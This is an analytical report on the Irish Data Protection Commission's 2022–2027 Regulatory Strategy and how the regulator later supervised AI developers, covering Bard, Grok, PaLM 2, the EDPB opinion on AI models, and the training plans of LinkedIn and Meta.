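# Ireland's Data Protection Commission Regulatory Strategy 2022–2027 and its AI priorities

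## The regulator and the strategy it adopted in 2021

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) is Ireland's privacy regulator, which enforces the law on how organisations use information about people. In December 2021 it published a Regulatory Strategy for 2022 to 2027 (the Strategy), with five goals and commitments under each. The Strategy mostly covers how the DPC chooses which cases to take up and when it advises a company or punishes it. These choices matter outside Ireland because many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and several of them now build AI systems using data about people across the EU.

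### How the law gives Ireland the lead

The DPC's main task is to enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 25 May 2018. The GDPR covers personal data, which is any information that relates to an identifiable person. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The term "processing" is broad and includes collecting, storing, consulting, sharing and deleting data. A company that trains a language model on social media posts is processing personal data wherever a post can identify someone.

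The controller needs a legal basis for all of this processing. Consent is the familiar one, but legitimate interests matters most for AI training. It allows processing without consent on three conditions: the controller or someone else has a lawful interest at stake, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the individual's own interests or rights do not override it. The last condition requires weighing the interests on each side, so safeguards such as a workable opt-out can change the outcome. To process special category data, such as data on health, religion or trade union membership, the controller must also meet one of a short list of stricter conditions.

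When planned processing is likely to create a high risk for people, the controller must first write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). It covers what the processing involves, whether it is necessary, the risks to individuals and how the controller will address them. If a high risk remains despite these safeguards, the controller must consult the regulator before it starts processing.

A company active in several EU countries deals with one lead supervisory authority, the regulator of the country where it has its main establishment, generally its headquarters. The Data Protection Commission's *Public consultation on the DPC's Regulatory Strategy 2020 to 2025* (2020) describes the procedure. The lead authority investigates, writes a draft decision, sends it to the other regulators concerned and tries to reach agreement with them. If that fails, the dispute goes to the European Data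 Protection Board (EDPB), where the national regulators sit together. *Our thoughts on what the DPC should do* (2021), a submission from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, names Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple among the companies for which the DPC is lead authority. The DPC is therefore normally the first regulator to take a view on a new use of Europeans' data by those companies.

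The DPC can take that view through supervision or an inquiry. Supervision means monitoring and consulting controllers outside complaints and formal investigations. Each supervisory exchange is called an engagement, and either side can start one. Typically, the company describes a plan, and the DPC asks questions, reads the documents and makes recommendations. An inquiry is a formal statutory investigation that can end in a finding of infringement, an order to change or stop the processing, or a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The other regulators can formally object only to a draft decision, which an engagement does not produce.

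Companies do not need permission from the Data Protection Commission (DPC) to launch a product. In the 2020 consultation paper, the DPC contrasted itself with economic regulators, whose approval companies must seek in advance. Its influence before a launch therefore depends on hearing about the product in time, and on the company believing that the DPC will use its formal powers if the company ignores its advice.

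### How the DPC wrote the Strategy

The DPC took two years to finalise the Strategy and twice changed the period it covered. The first round of consultation, on a plan for 2020 to 2025, ran from 4 December 2019 to 24 January 2020, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Public Consultation on the DPC's Regulatory Strategy 2020-2025* (2019). The DPC planned to publish a full draft in early 2020, but that draft, the Data Protection Commission's *DPC Ireland Regulatory Strategy* (2021), did not come out until 23 April 2021. It covered 2021 to 2026, and submissions were due by 30 June. The DPC published the final version, covering 2022 to 2027, on 22 December 2021 under the then commissioner, Helen Dixon.

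In the first round, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked unusually open questions about how to balance individual complaints against problems that affect millions of people, which of its corrective powers deterred companies most, and what evidence could show which of its activities worked. It had a practical reason to ask, because its workload was heavy and its funding does not automatically rise with the number of cases. The Irish parliament votes on its budget, and it keeps none of the fines it imposes. *A Five Year Plan for Data Protection in Ireland*, a summary of the April 2021 draft by the law firm ByrneWallace Shields, reports that the DPC received over 80,000 contacts in the GDPR's first two years and opened 15,025 cases on behalf of individuals.

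Companies' representatives liked the draft. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank with multinational companies among its members, supported the plan to focus on the greatest risks and let individual complaints drive less of the work. In its submission, CIPL (2021), it argued that attention to individual complaints had sometimes obscured larger strategic problems in British financial regulation. It also proposed requiring people to complain to the company before asking the DPC to step in, and it wanted the DPC, when deciding on enforcement, to give credit to companies that invest in their privacy programmes.

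The DPC later reported that its risk-based approach had "resonated with the majority of commentators", as quoted by the legal blog Inside Privacy. The commentators were those who chose to write in, and the ICCL was not part of the majority on enforcement.

### The five goals

The April draft already contained the final text's five goals and its motto, "to do more, for more". Mondaq's *The Data Protection Commission's Annual Report for 2021* describes the goals as interconnected and equal in priority, which is how CIPL had asked the DPC to present them. Many of the strategy's concrete promises appear in *Overview of regulatory strategies of European Data Protection Authorities for 2023* (Barros Vale, 2023), a country-by-country survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit.

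1. **Regulate consistently and effectively.** The DPC promised quarterly case studies on how it applies and enforces the GDPR. It also promised to publish the findings of an independent review of its capacity and future resource needs.
2. **Safeguard individuals and promote data protection awareness.** Here it planned campaigns in the mainstream media and fuller guidance on how it handles complaints, including how it recognises a systemic risk among them.
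3. **Prioritise the protection of children and other vulnerable groups.** The DPC undertook to define the specific protections these groups need, to work with advocates and other regulators, and to promote codes of conduct on the use of their data.
4. **Bring clarity to stakeholders.** One commitment was to widen its network of data protection officers, the staff who oversee compliance inside organisations, so that other privacy staff could join.
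5. **Support organisations and drive compliance.** This goal covers the DPC's dealings with companies, including sanctions, and its work on present and future laws that intersect with the GDPR.

Little of this would have been a problem for a large platform. The passages relevant to platforms are about how the DPC chooses its cases and tools.

The DPC decided to put its resources into systemic cases ahead of individual complaints, because resolving a complaint usually helps one person, while changing a platform's default settings can help every user. It also committed to collective investigation, which lets it investigate the shared cause of many complaints once instead of working through them in turn. It had raised this idea in the first consultation, and CIPL called it "an interesting new option" while asking for details. In AI training, one company's decision affects millions of accounts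 in the same way, so both commitments suggest that the regulator will give it early attention, though they don't specify what form that would take.

The DPC also promised guidance on the scope of its inquiries into multinationals. An inquiry's scope determines which questions it can answer. In the first consultation, the DPC had said that before opening an inquiry it would consider how the case might clarify the law for others. On that approach, an inquiry is partly a way to produce precedent, and the DPC would want to choose its cases with some care.

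Two further commitments did most to shape the DPC's later dealings with AI developers. It described engagement as a regulatory tool equal to enforcement, and it said it would prioritise sanctions for wilful, negligent or criminal conduct. Together these give companies a fairly clear incentive to consult the DPC early. A company that does so, hands over its DPIA and acts on the recommendations will be hard to portray as wilful or negligent, even if some of its processing later turns out to be unlawful. A company that launches first and explains afterwards lacks that protection. The sanctions priority is still broad, since negligence covers a good deal of ordinary corporate carelessness.

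The Strategy also committed the DPC to using its full range of powers, including fines. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, those powers range from warnings about planned processing, through reprimands and orders to comply, to temporary or permanent bans on processing. The Strategy has no rule for when the DPC should move from advice to an inquiry. Its approach can be called "engagement-first", but that label is not the DPC's own and describes only a tendency, since the Strategy left the DPC free to open an inquiry into an AI developer on the first day.

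### No mention of artificial intelligence

The Strategy does not use the words "artificial intelligence", which is a little odd because the Data Protection Commission (DPC) had used them two years earlier. In its first consultation, the DPC listed artificial intelligence, facial recognition, blockchain and advertising technology as fast-moving fields where companies and regulators would have to work out what the GDPR requires. It also criticised some recent advances as having gone ahead without regard to data protection or to whether they solved an actual problem.

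Three commitments in the final text come closest to addressing AI. The DPC wanted to cultivate "technological foresight", which in Barros Vale's summary means anticipating future regulatory developments. It also promised a Technological Policy and undertook to engage with laws that intersect with the GDPR, which would later include the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal. Any of these commitments could have included work on AI, but none required it or set a deadline or measure relating to it.

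The most likely explanation is that the DPC saw no need to single out a technology. The GDPR rests on general principles that apply to machine-learning models much as they do to paper files, and a strategy about method can be just as general. This reasoning has some merit, since a list of priority technologies drawn up in December 2021 could easily have given blockchain as much prominence as AI, as the consultation paper did.

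Barros Vale's survey for the Future of Privacy Forum lists AI and biometrics as an enforcement priority in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The French authority had just created an AI department that would write guidance on building datasets for training algorithms, and planned checks on cameras equipped with predictive software. The Dutch authority had set up an "algorithmic supervisor" to identify AI risks across sectors. The British regulator planned to tackle discrimination by AI systems in hiring, social benefits and credit. Ireland appears instead under children's data, codes of conduct, training for privacy staff and complaint handling.

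The comparison is somewhat unfair to the DPC. When the survey came out in February 2023, the French department and the Dutch supervisor were only weeks old, and the Irish text dated from fourteen months earlier. The Belgian, Czech, Danish, Spanish and Swedish plans in the survey contain no AI priority either, but none of those countries' regulators is the lead authority for Google, Facebook and Microsoft together, as the DPC is. In hindsight, the French plan to write guidance on training data stands out, because the DPC supervised most of the largest holders of such data in Europe.

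### The case for harder enforcement

The sharpest criticism of the draft came from the ICCL, in a letter of 25 June 2021 by its senior fellow Johnny Ryan. He had given evidence on the DPC to the Irish parliament's justice committee that April, at the same hearing as the commissioner. Ryan approved of the focus on risk and accepted that the DPC's resources were finite, but he objected to what the DPC proposed to do about the risks it identified.

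His first recommendation was that the DPC's highest priority should be "robust, adversarial enforcement against unlawful data processing by Big Tech". He granted that the DPC had enforced the law against public bodies, for example over the Public Services Card, a state identity card. But he saw severe under-enforcement against dominant private companies, and he thought smaller firms copied what those companies got away with. He thought that guidance would not fix this, and that companies learn what the law means when a regulator punishes several years of systematic infringement. He said the penalties should include bans on processing where possible.

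In the final text, the DPC kept fines and orders available and gave priority to punishing the worst conduct, but it did not make an adversarial stance towards large technology companies its first priority. It kept five equal goals and retained engagement as a separate tool.

The ICCL's second main recommendation was that the DPC ask the minister for two additional commissioners and ask the state for an independent review of how to reform and strengthen the office. The DPC did promise to publish an independent review, but only of its capacity and resource needs. Such a review can establish that a regulator needs more staff, but it is less likely to examine whether the regulator uses its existing staff well, which was the ICCL's point.

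Of the ICCL's lower-priority requests, the strategy best reflects the one for cooperation with competition authorities. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC publishes Regulatory Strategy for 2022-2027* (2021) mentions new partnerships, and work on intersecting laws would be difficult without them. The strategy does less to meet the request for transparency, in which the ICCL sought regular statistics on how often the DPC used its powers of investigation and sanction. The ICCL said other regulators had supplied such statistics and the DPC had refused. Quarterly case studies are useful to a compliance department, but the DPC selects them, so readers cannot calculate a rate of enforcement from them.

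The remaining dispute was about complaints. ICCL argued that Article 57(1)(f) of the GDPR requires the DPC to investigate every complaint that the complainant does not withdraw, and that parts of the draft seemed to conflict with this duty. The Article requires a regulator to "handle" complaints and investigate them "to the extent appropriate", so the regulator may not ignore a complaint but has some discretion over how far to investigate it. Other authorities have used that discretion in opposite ways. According to Barros Vale, the Danish regulator planned to examine fewer individual complaints in depth and to choose far-reaching cases on its own initiative, while the Swedish regulator was moving towards complaint-based supervision, which it believed would let it complete more enforcement cases. The DPC's preference for systemic cases is therefore legally defensible, but it gives ordinary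 complaints lower priority.

Dixon's office answered the wider charge of weak enforcement in its annual report for 2021, which she launched on 24 February 2022. According to Inside Privacy's *Irish Data Protection Commission Publishes 2021 Annual Report*, European regulators were working on common measures of their output, and the DPC wanted those measures to go beyond "superficial totting exercises" and the assumption that "the bigger the fine, the greater the change of behaviour it will herald". The report contrasted a decision of several hundred pages on the operations of large multinationals, with effects on millions of people, with a two-line decision on a comparatively simple issue, though each counts as one decision in a league table.

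This is right as a point about statistics but weaker as a reply to the ICCL, because Ryan had asked for dissuasive penalties and bans on processing, not for the DPC to maximise its total fines. A ban can hurt a company much more than a fine, and it would not show up in a total of fines. The underlying disagreement is about what makes a large company change its behaviour, and neither side offered much evidence. The DPC had asked the public in the first consultation which of its powers deterred most.

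Barros Vale found that the nine largest GDPR fines up to February 2023 had all come since July 2021, and saw this as a sign that European regulators were moving from raising awareness towards strict enforcement. The DPC was part of this shift. It concluded two inquiries into Meta, Facebook's parent company, in January 2023, so its preference for engagement evidently did not stop it from finishing large cases.

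### Supervision before 2022

The DPC was already engaging directly with organisations before it called engagement a regulatory tool. Two years before the Strategy took effect, the first consultation paper listed this among the DPC's activities, particularly with organisations that process the data of a significant number of people. The DPC wanted to understand their business models and find potential problems before they happened. It also advised companies whose DPIAs had left high risks unresolved, and government departments that were planning new laws on personal data. When the Strategy came out, Inside Privacy similarly remarked that some of its objectives simply reframed existing work.

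This work already extended to products that had not yet reached the public. When the Data Protection Commission (DPC) learned of a new product that could harm many people, it aimed to act quickly and make sure that the company changed it "before it is even introduced", through either discussion or a formal warning. This approach, described two years before the Strategy, closely matches how the DPC later dealt with AI developers.

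In the same paper, the DPC promised to measure "the concrete impact of our engagement efforts", and it planned to publish an implementation and measurement plan with the final Strategy. CIPL, from the industry side, also asked for a way to count the problems that companies fix after advice alone. The December 2021 announcement of the Strategy linked to the text and to a report on the consultation feedback, but did not mention a measurement plan.

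## 2022 to 2024: generative AI reaches the regulator

The Strategy had been in effect for almost eighteen months when Google prepared to release its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, in the EU. Bard ran on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. The DPC, Google's lead authority, learned of the plan in June 2023, shortly before the launch.

### The delay to Bard

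Deputy commissioner Graham Doyle told the press that Google had "recently informed" the DPC of its plan to launch Bard that week, according to Silicon Republic. The DPC had received no detailed briefing and had seen no data protection impact assessment or supporting documents. It asked Google for this material urgently and put further questions to the company. Gizmodo reported Doyle's announcement that Bard would "not now launch this week". The DPC also planned to share what it learned with other European regulators, according to Engadget's *Google forced to delay Bard AI's EU launch over privacy concerns*. The headline's "forced" is a little strong, since Google could have launched anyway and risked an inquiry.

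Google announced the EU launch a month later, on 13 July. It had first made changes, "in particular increased transparency and changes to controls for users", according to a DPC spokesperson quoted by the law firm Akin Gump in *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023). Users could now find out how Google used their data and opt out of some of those uses.

This is a decent result, and the DPC got it without opening an inquiry. But the changes it singled out were for people who use the chatbot, and people whose data were in the training text might never open Bard. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the DPC's later account of its AI work, describes supervision as a way to influence product design "at the pre-processing stage". The DPC asked for documents early enough to influence Bard as a product, but Google had already trained the model.

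### The High Court case over Grok

By mid-2024 the large developers were talking to the DPC regularly. Commissioner Dale Sunderland told Reuters that Google, Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and OpenAI had all engaged extensively with the DPC and were asking for its views on new products. The interview appears in Echo Live's *Tech giants working closely on AI compliance, says Data Protection Commission*. The DPC also said its powers had not yet been tested on AI.

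On 8 August 2024, the DPC applied to the Irish High Court for an urgent order against X, formerly Twitter. X had been training its AI tool Grok on the public posts of users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). The DPC relied on section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, which lets it ask the court to suspend, restrict or prohibit processing when people's rights need urgent protection. It had never used the section before, and no other lead authority had taken such action, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). The DPC announced the same day that X had agreed to suspend the processing.

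The agreement covered the public posts that X had processed for training between 7 May and 1 August 2024. On 4 September the court struck out the case after X gave a permanent undertaking about the same data (The Irish Times, *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved*, 2024). X undertook to delete the data, according to The Journal, an Irish news site.

The terms that the Irish press reported from the courtroom covered only data from those three months and did not stop X from training on later posts. Newsday, an American newspaper, reported more broadly that X had agreed to stop processing user data for Grok permanently, and the law firm Simmons & Simmons wrote much the same in *DPC 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The case ended before the court had to rule on whether X had a legal basis for the training. The DPC opened an inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

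The DPC went to court over X and not over other developers because of how the companies behaved. Google held Bard back while the DPC asked questions. Meta paused its plan to train on European users' posts in June 2024. A gaming platform added an opt-out to an AI system that evaluates players' speech, according to Simmons & Simmons. X, by contrast, had been processing posts for three months. Ms Justice Reynolds, who heard the application, remarked that X seemed to accept that stronger safeguards were necessary but had introduced them months after the processing began, and not for all users at once. She was satisfied that the matter was urgent because X was using data from that period for training. The Data Protection Commission (2024) published her remarks when the case ended.

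An inquiry would have been poorly suited to this because the training could have continued until the inquiry ended. The DPC had also tried talking to X before the application, and described that engagement as "extensive".

The case gives some support to the argument Johnny Ryan of the ICCL made in 2021, that the DPC should ban processing where it could. A court application stopped X from using the posts almost at once, after extensive talks had failed to. But this is only one case, and X had less to lose than a company with a product launch at stake, because it could give up three months of posts and keep collecting new ones.

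### The inquiry into PaLM 2

Eight days after the X case ended, the DPC opened a formal inquiry into Google over Pathways Language Model 2 (PaLM 2), the model behind Bard at its European launch. The inquiry, announced on 12 September, concerns whether Google complied with any duty to carry out a DPIA before it processed Europeans' personal data to develop the model (Data Protection Commission, 2024). Google said it would work constructively with the DPC.

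The scope is narrow. The DPC has to decide whether the training was risky enough to require a DPIA and, if so, whether Google carried one out in time. It can answer both questions without deciding whether the training itself was lawful.

The difference between assessing a product and assessing its model had been apparent since Google postponed Bard in June 2023. On 15 June, the same week, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office asked Google for any DPIA on Bard or on PaLM 2 itself, treating the chatbot and the model as separate possible subjects (ICO, 2023). An assessment of a chatbot would mostly cover risks from what users type into it, while an assessment of the model would have to cover risks to everyone whose data was used to train it.

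When the DPC opened the inquiry, Google had already moved its main AI products to the newer Gemini models (Fortune, 2024). A decision would therefore do little to change PaLM 2 and would matter mainly as a precedent. If the DPC finds that Google needed a DPIA before training, other developers will struggle to argue that an assessment at the product stage is enough.

The DPC appears not to have announced a decision in its PaLM 2 inquiry by December 2026. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) does not include it among the large cross-border inquiries that ended or reached a key stage that year. In September 2026 the DPC fined Google €403 million over location data, in a separate investigation begun in 2020, according to The Irish Times' *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches* (2026). The PaLM 2 question is much narrower and ought to take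 less time. But inquiries that take nearly that long will usually end after the developer has replaced the model.

### Why the DPC went to the EDPB

On 4 September 2024, the day the X case ended, the DPC asked the EDPB for a formal opinion on AI models. Article 64(2) of the GDPR allows any national regulator to request one on a matter of general application. This was the DPC's first such request, and the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald thought it might signal a new approach to novel legal questions (*All I want for Christmas is…an EDPB opinion*).

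The DPC requested the opinion mostly for practical reasons. It had received complaints about AI training from people in Ireland and, through other regulators, from elsewhere in the EEA. The DPC wrote in its *Request for an Opinion of the European Data Protection Board* (2024) that national regulators already held different views on some of the main issues, and that the EDPB had no common position on the legal basis for training or on whether a finished model still involves personal data. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) lists the French, Dutch, Belgian and Hamburg authorities among those that had taken a stance on AI training.

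These disagreements are a particular problem for a lead authority. If the DPC had decided the complaints on its own reading of the law, any regulator that read the law differently could have objected to each draft decision. A common position also affects supervision, because the other regulators could use the opinion to help set the standard that the DPC applies when it advises a company in private. Sunderland said in December that the opinion would support the DPC's engagement with developers "before they launch on the EU market" (Data Protection Commission, 2024).

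The request closely fits two of the Strategy's goals: regulating consistently and bringing clarity to stakeholders. The DPC gave harmonisation and clarity as its aims, though it did not cite the Strategy in the request or its announcements. It had earlier hoped to clarify the law through well-chosen inquiries. The EDPB's opinion took fifteen weeks, far less time than any large inquiry, but an opinion cannot establish what a particular company did.

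### What the EDPB decided

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* on 17 December 2024 in response to questions from the DPC. The opinion covers models trained on personal data, and the DPC's first question was whether such a model still contains personal data.

The EDPB did not accept that AI models trained on personal data are always anonymous and therefore outside the GDPR. Developers could argue that they are, because a trained model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters, and contains no list of names that anyone could look up. But the EDPB reasoned that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters and that people can sometimes extract it, deliberately or by accident. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely, for every person in the training data, that someone could extract that person's data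 directly from the model or that a query could produce it. Regulators must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, the time and the available technology.

Each model therefore needs its own assessment, and the developer has to supply the evidence. Regulators can examine how the developer chose and filtered its sources, whether it used privacy-preserving training methods, and how well the model resisted attacks designed to recover training data. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the kind of attack tested. A model open to the public may need tougher testing than one that only a company's employees can reach. If the documentation does not support the claim of anonymity, the regulator may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. This standard is hard to meet for a general-purpose model trained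 on text about millions of people.

The EDPB was more accommodating on the legal basis for training, accepting that a company may rely on legitimate interests if it meets the usual conditions. The interest must be lawful, clearly described and real, and developing a conversational assistant can qualify. The company must then show that it needs all the personal data it uses and that no less intrusive method would work.

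The balancing of interests depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect. Relevant facts include whether their posts were public, what privacy settings the site offered, what relationship they have with the company, and whether they know their data are online. These factors tend to favour a platform that trains on its own users' data over a company that collects text from across the web, because the platform can at least notify the people concerned.

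Extra safeguards can tip the balance in a company's favour, but the EDPB excluded measures that the law already requires. People have a right to object when a company relies on legitimate interests, so an objection form that only meets the legal minimum would not count. The company would have to offer something better, such as an opt-out that requires no reasons.

The DPC had also asked how unlawful training affects a model's later use. If the model still contains personal data and the same company uses it, regulators must judge case by case how far the original breach affects that use. If another company deploys the model, regulators should consider whether that company appropriately checked how the developer trained it, including whether a regulator or court had found an infringement. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the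 earlier breach should not make that operation unlawful.

This leaves developers a way to keep a model they trained unlawfully, but the strict test for anonymity will make it hard to use, and regulators can still act against the training itself. The issue mattered in Ireland, where X had agreed to delete three months of posts but the reported terms of its undertaking did not cover what Grok might already have learned from them.

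The EDPB left several important subjects out of the opinion, including DPIAs, the issue in the PaLM 2 inquiry, and any analysis of special category (sensitive) data. It did cite a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the ban on processing sensitive data applies to the whole set unless an exception is available. Social media posts often include remarks about health, religion and politics, so a company could meet every condition for legitimate interests and still breach this ban.

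Lawyers who advise companies had hoped for more practical answers. Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues wrote in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, "We are partway there". That seems about right, because the DPC got a common framework, which serves the goal of consistency well, but less of the clarity it wanted. So many answers depend on the individual case, and the DPC will usually have to be the first regulator to assess cases involving the largest developers.

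### Guidance, new commissioners and the Technological Policy

The DPC issued its first guidance on AI, covering large language models and data protection, in July 2024. The guidance was for organisations that use AI products as well as those that build them. The EDPB did not yet have a common position, so the DPC could explain the risks and duties but not settle the disputed questions about training.

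Helen Dixon, the DPC's sole commissioner when it adopted the Strategy, left in early 2024. Des Hogan and Dale Sunderland succeeded her, with Hogan as chair. Niamh Sweeney joined them in October 2025, completing the move to a three-person commission, the size the ICCL had asked for in 2021. Hogan and Sunderland took X to court within months of their appointment. The new leadership may have been more willing to do so, but X's conduct explains the decision at least as well.

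It is unclear whether the DPC published the Technological Policy it promised in the Strategy. The new guidance it highlighted for 2025 includes no document of that name, although that list is not exhaustive. The DPC still includes "cultivating technological foresight" in its mission. It has done more on its related promise to engage with laws that intersect with the GDPR. Simmons & Simmons report that it created a post in 2024 to coordinate with other regulators. By 2025, one of its deputy commissioners had the AI Act in her job title.

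## 2025: AI training plans and an AI agent under supervision

After the EDPB adopted its opinion on AI models in December 2024, Meta revived the training it had paused, LinkedIn proposed similar training, and OpenAI wanted to launch an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks for a user. The DPC dealt with all three plans through supervision and opened no inquiry into any of them.

### LinkedIn, from first notice to follow-up

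In March 2025, LinkedIn told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it intended to train its own generative AI models on the personal data of members in the EEA, starting in early November. This gave the DPC about eight months for its review, far more than Google had given it for Bard. The DPC describes this kind of supervision as voluntary.

The DPC first read LinkedIn's data protection documents and questioned the company. It found "a series of risks and other issues", according to its *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025), and sent LinkedIn its concerns with recommendations. These covered transparency, special category data, the data of members under 18, and data minimisation, the rule that a company should use no more data than its purpose requires.

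LinkedIn then improved its notices to show members which data it would use and how to opt out. It reduced the kinds of data it would train on and limited them to a shorter period. It strengthened the measures that keep minors' data out of training and added filters for potentially sensitive information on certain pages and groups, including trade union content. It also gave the DPC more detailed documentation, including a compatibility assessment, which is an analysis of whether a new use of data fits the purpose for which it was collected.

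The reduction in data is probably the most valuable change, because it protects members who never read a notice. But the DPC has not said which data or which years LinkedIn dropped, so outsiders cannot tell how large the reduction was. The filters are also hard to judge, because the DPC mentions only certain pages and groups, and members can just as easily mention their union in an ordinary post.

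LinkedIn set 3 November as the start date for AI training and made participation the default, though it excluded private messages. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, urged members in *LinkedIn and your data* (2025) to object before that date because the AI system could not "unlearn" data it had already used. An objection after that date therefore protects a member only from later training. The DPC published a statement with opt-out directions on 7 November. LinkedIn should have notified its members by then, but the DPC's advice would have been more useful a week earlier.

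The DPC required LinkedIn to report within five months of the launch, so by early April 2026, on how well its safeguards were working. Neither LinkedIn nor the DPC appears to have published that report.

Andreas Carney, a data protection lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thought the early contact had "worked to the benefit of both the DPC and LinkedIn". LinkedIn kept to its planned start, and the DPC obtained changes while they were still useful, before the data went into a model.

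### Meta's return and the challenges to it

In March 2024, Meta had brought the DPC its plan to train its large language model on public content that adults had shared on Facebook and Instagram across the EEA. The DPC objected to parts of the plan and asked for a pause, which Meta agreed to in June 2024. Meta sent the DPC updated documents in February 2025, after the EDPB's opinion, and later announced that training would begin on 27 May.

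For the second review, the DPC also collected feedback from other European regulators. The *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists Meta's changes. Meta gave users a longer notice period and an easier-to-use objection form that worked inside the apps and was available in every European country. It also explained how users could keep their published posts out of training by switching them all from public to private. It updated its de-identification, which removes details that point to a particular person, and its filters on the training data and the model's output.

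Meta relied on legitimate interests, so under the EDPB's opinion only those changes that went beyond the legal minimum could count in its favour. Clear notices and a working objection form are part of that minimum. The longer notice period and the technical measures seem more likely to exceed it, but the DPC published no test of how well the filters or the de-identification work.

It did ask Meta to evaluate them. In May 2025 the DPC expected Meta's report that October. In its annual report, the DPC gives no date and says the evaluation is due once Meta has completed a training run with European data. That may be a sensible time to test a safeguard, but the model will already exist when the assessment arrives.

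Before the DPC had finished, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb announced on 14 May that it had sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter, as The Star's *Meta faces row over plan to use European data for AI* (2025) reports. Its founder, Max Schrems, called it "laughable" that Meta needed everyone's data to train AI, disputing that Meta met the necessity condition for legitimate interests. In the letter, noyb gave Meta until 21 May to justify itself or sign an undertaking to stop, and pointed out that neither the DPC nor any other regulator had approved the plan, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta sent cease and desist letter over AI training*.

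In its letter to Meta, the Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet, 2025) cited the EU Court of Justice's 2023 ruling against the company, in which users' reasonable expectations counted against using their data for advertising. The council thought the same reasoning applied to AI training, because people who posted holiday photographs in 2012 had even less reason to expect their data to be used to train a language model than to be used for advertising.

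The consumer advice centre of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an interim injunction against Meta, which the court refused on 23 May 2025. After a summary examination, the court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and that no less intrusive method would work as well. It gave weight to the posts being public and to users' ability to object or make them private. It also noted that its view matched that of the DPC, which had taken no action against Meta.

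Hamburg's data protection commissioner had been preparing an urgent order against Meta but dropped the plan after the ruling. In August the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig rejected a similar application from a Dutch foundation, SOMI, because it saw no urgency. Meta could therefore go ahead with the training, but neither court made a final ruling on whether it was lawful.

### The demonstration of ChatGPT Agent

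OpenAI's case was about what an AI product does with a user's data once it is running. In February 2025 the company told the DPC it planned to launch ChatGPT Agent in the EU as an optional feature. The agent can look for a product, compare flight prices or book a restaurant table. OpenAI trained it to ask for confirmation before significant steps, such as completing a booking or logging in to a private account.

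After reviewing the DPIA, the DPC asked for a technical demonstration of the agent's back end so that it could see the guardrails OpenAI had described. OpenAI showed it the guardrails and the security measures. A demonstration is a better check than a DPIA, which contains only the company's own description of its controls. But the company still runs the demonstration, and the DPC does not mention any testing of its own.

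OpenAI then revised the safety and privacy section of its help pages, linked to it from the agent's introductory screens, and added a warning that users should monitor the agent because it has considerable authority to act for them. It launched the agent in the EU in July 2025. The DPC's account lists no change to what the agent could do or which accounts it could reach. The demonstration may have shown that the controls were good enough, but the DPC does not say so. The new warning also leaves much of the supervision to users, who may be using an agent so that they don't have to watch every step.

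The same annual report describes a smaller case in which the DPC did receive a follow-up report. In March 2025, Meta introduced facial recognition in the EU to detect "celeb-bait", advertisements that use a famous person's image to defraud people. The feature covered only public figures who had opted in. The DPC required an evaluation from Meta, received it that August and later shared it with other European regulators. The only finding the annual report mentions is that public figures and their teams had given Meta positive feedback. Company reports like this are useful to a regulator, but they need some independent checking.

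### What the 2025 figures count

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) recorded 1,222 supervision engagements in 2025, of which 498 were in multinational technology, by far the largest sector. It classed 352 of those 498 as directly related to technology companies. The DPC started 200 of these (57%) and the companies started 152 (43%). The law firm Arthur Cox applies these percentages to all 498 in its summary, but the DPC does not report who started the other 146.

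The 57% is some evidence that the DPC doesn't just wait for companies to call. Yet LinkedIn, Meta and OpenAI all approached the DPC about the plans described here, so its largest AI cases that year depended on companies coming forward. Colin Rooney, a partner at Arthur Cox, said in a podcast by the firm (2026) that clients are often nervous about approaching a regulator about a new product, and that the firm typically advises them to do it.

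The totals count engagements without measuring their results. In 2025, one engagement led LinkedIn to reduce the data it would use to train AI, while another led the online marketplace Etsy to add a help link to its customer-service chatbot and state in its privacy policy how long it keeps the transcripts. A count of engagements is much less informative than the measure of impact the DPC promised in its first consultation.

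In its annual report, the DPC links its work with sports bodies to Goal 4 of the Strategy, on clarity, and its work with charities and small firms to Goal 5, on supporting organisations. The entries on LinkedIn, Meta and OpenAI cite no goal, although Goal 5 would fit all three. This could simply reflect differences in how teams write their entries, but it means the DPC has not explained in its main public account of these cases how they serve the Strategy.

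### Neither approved nor found compliant

The DPC ended its statement on LinkedIn by saying that it had "not approved, or found compliant" the training. It saw no need for further intervention "at present" because LinkedIn's changes had sufficiently addressed its concerns. The annual report says that the DPC has also not approved Meta's training or found it compliant, and that the same is true of all its engagements. The May 2025 statement on Meta did not include this disclaimer.

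There is a good legal reason for the disclaimer. A regulator that declared a plan lawful after a private review would find it awkward to investigate the same plan later. The disclaimer keeps an inquiry possible and leaves the company with no official approval to cite in court.

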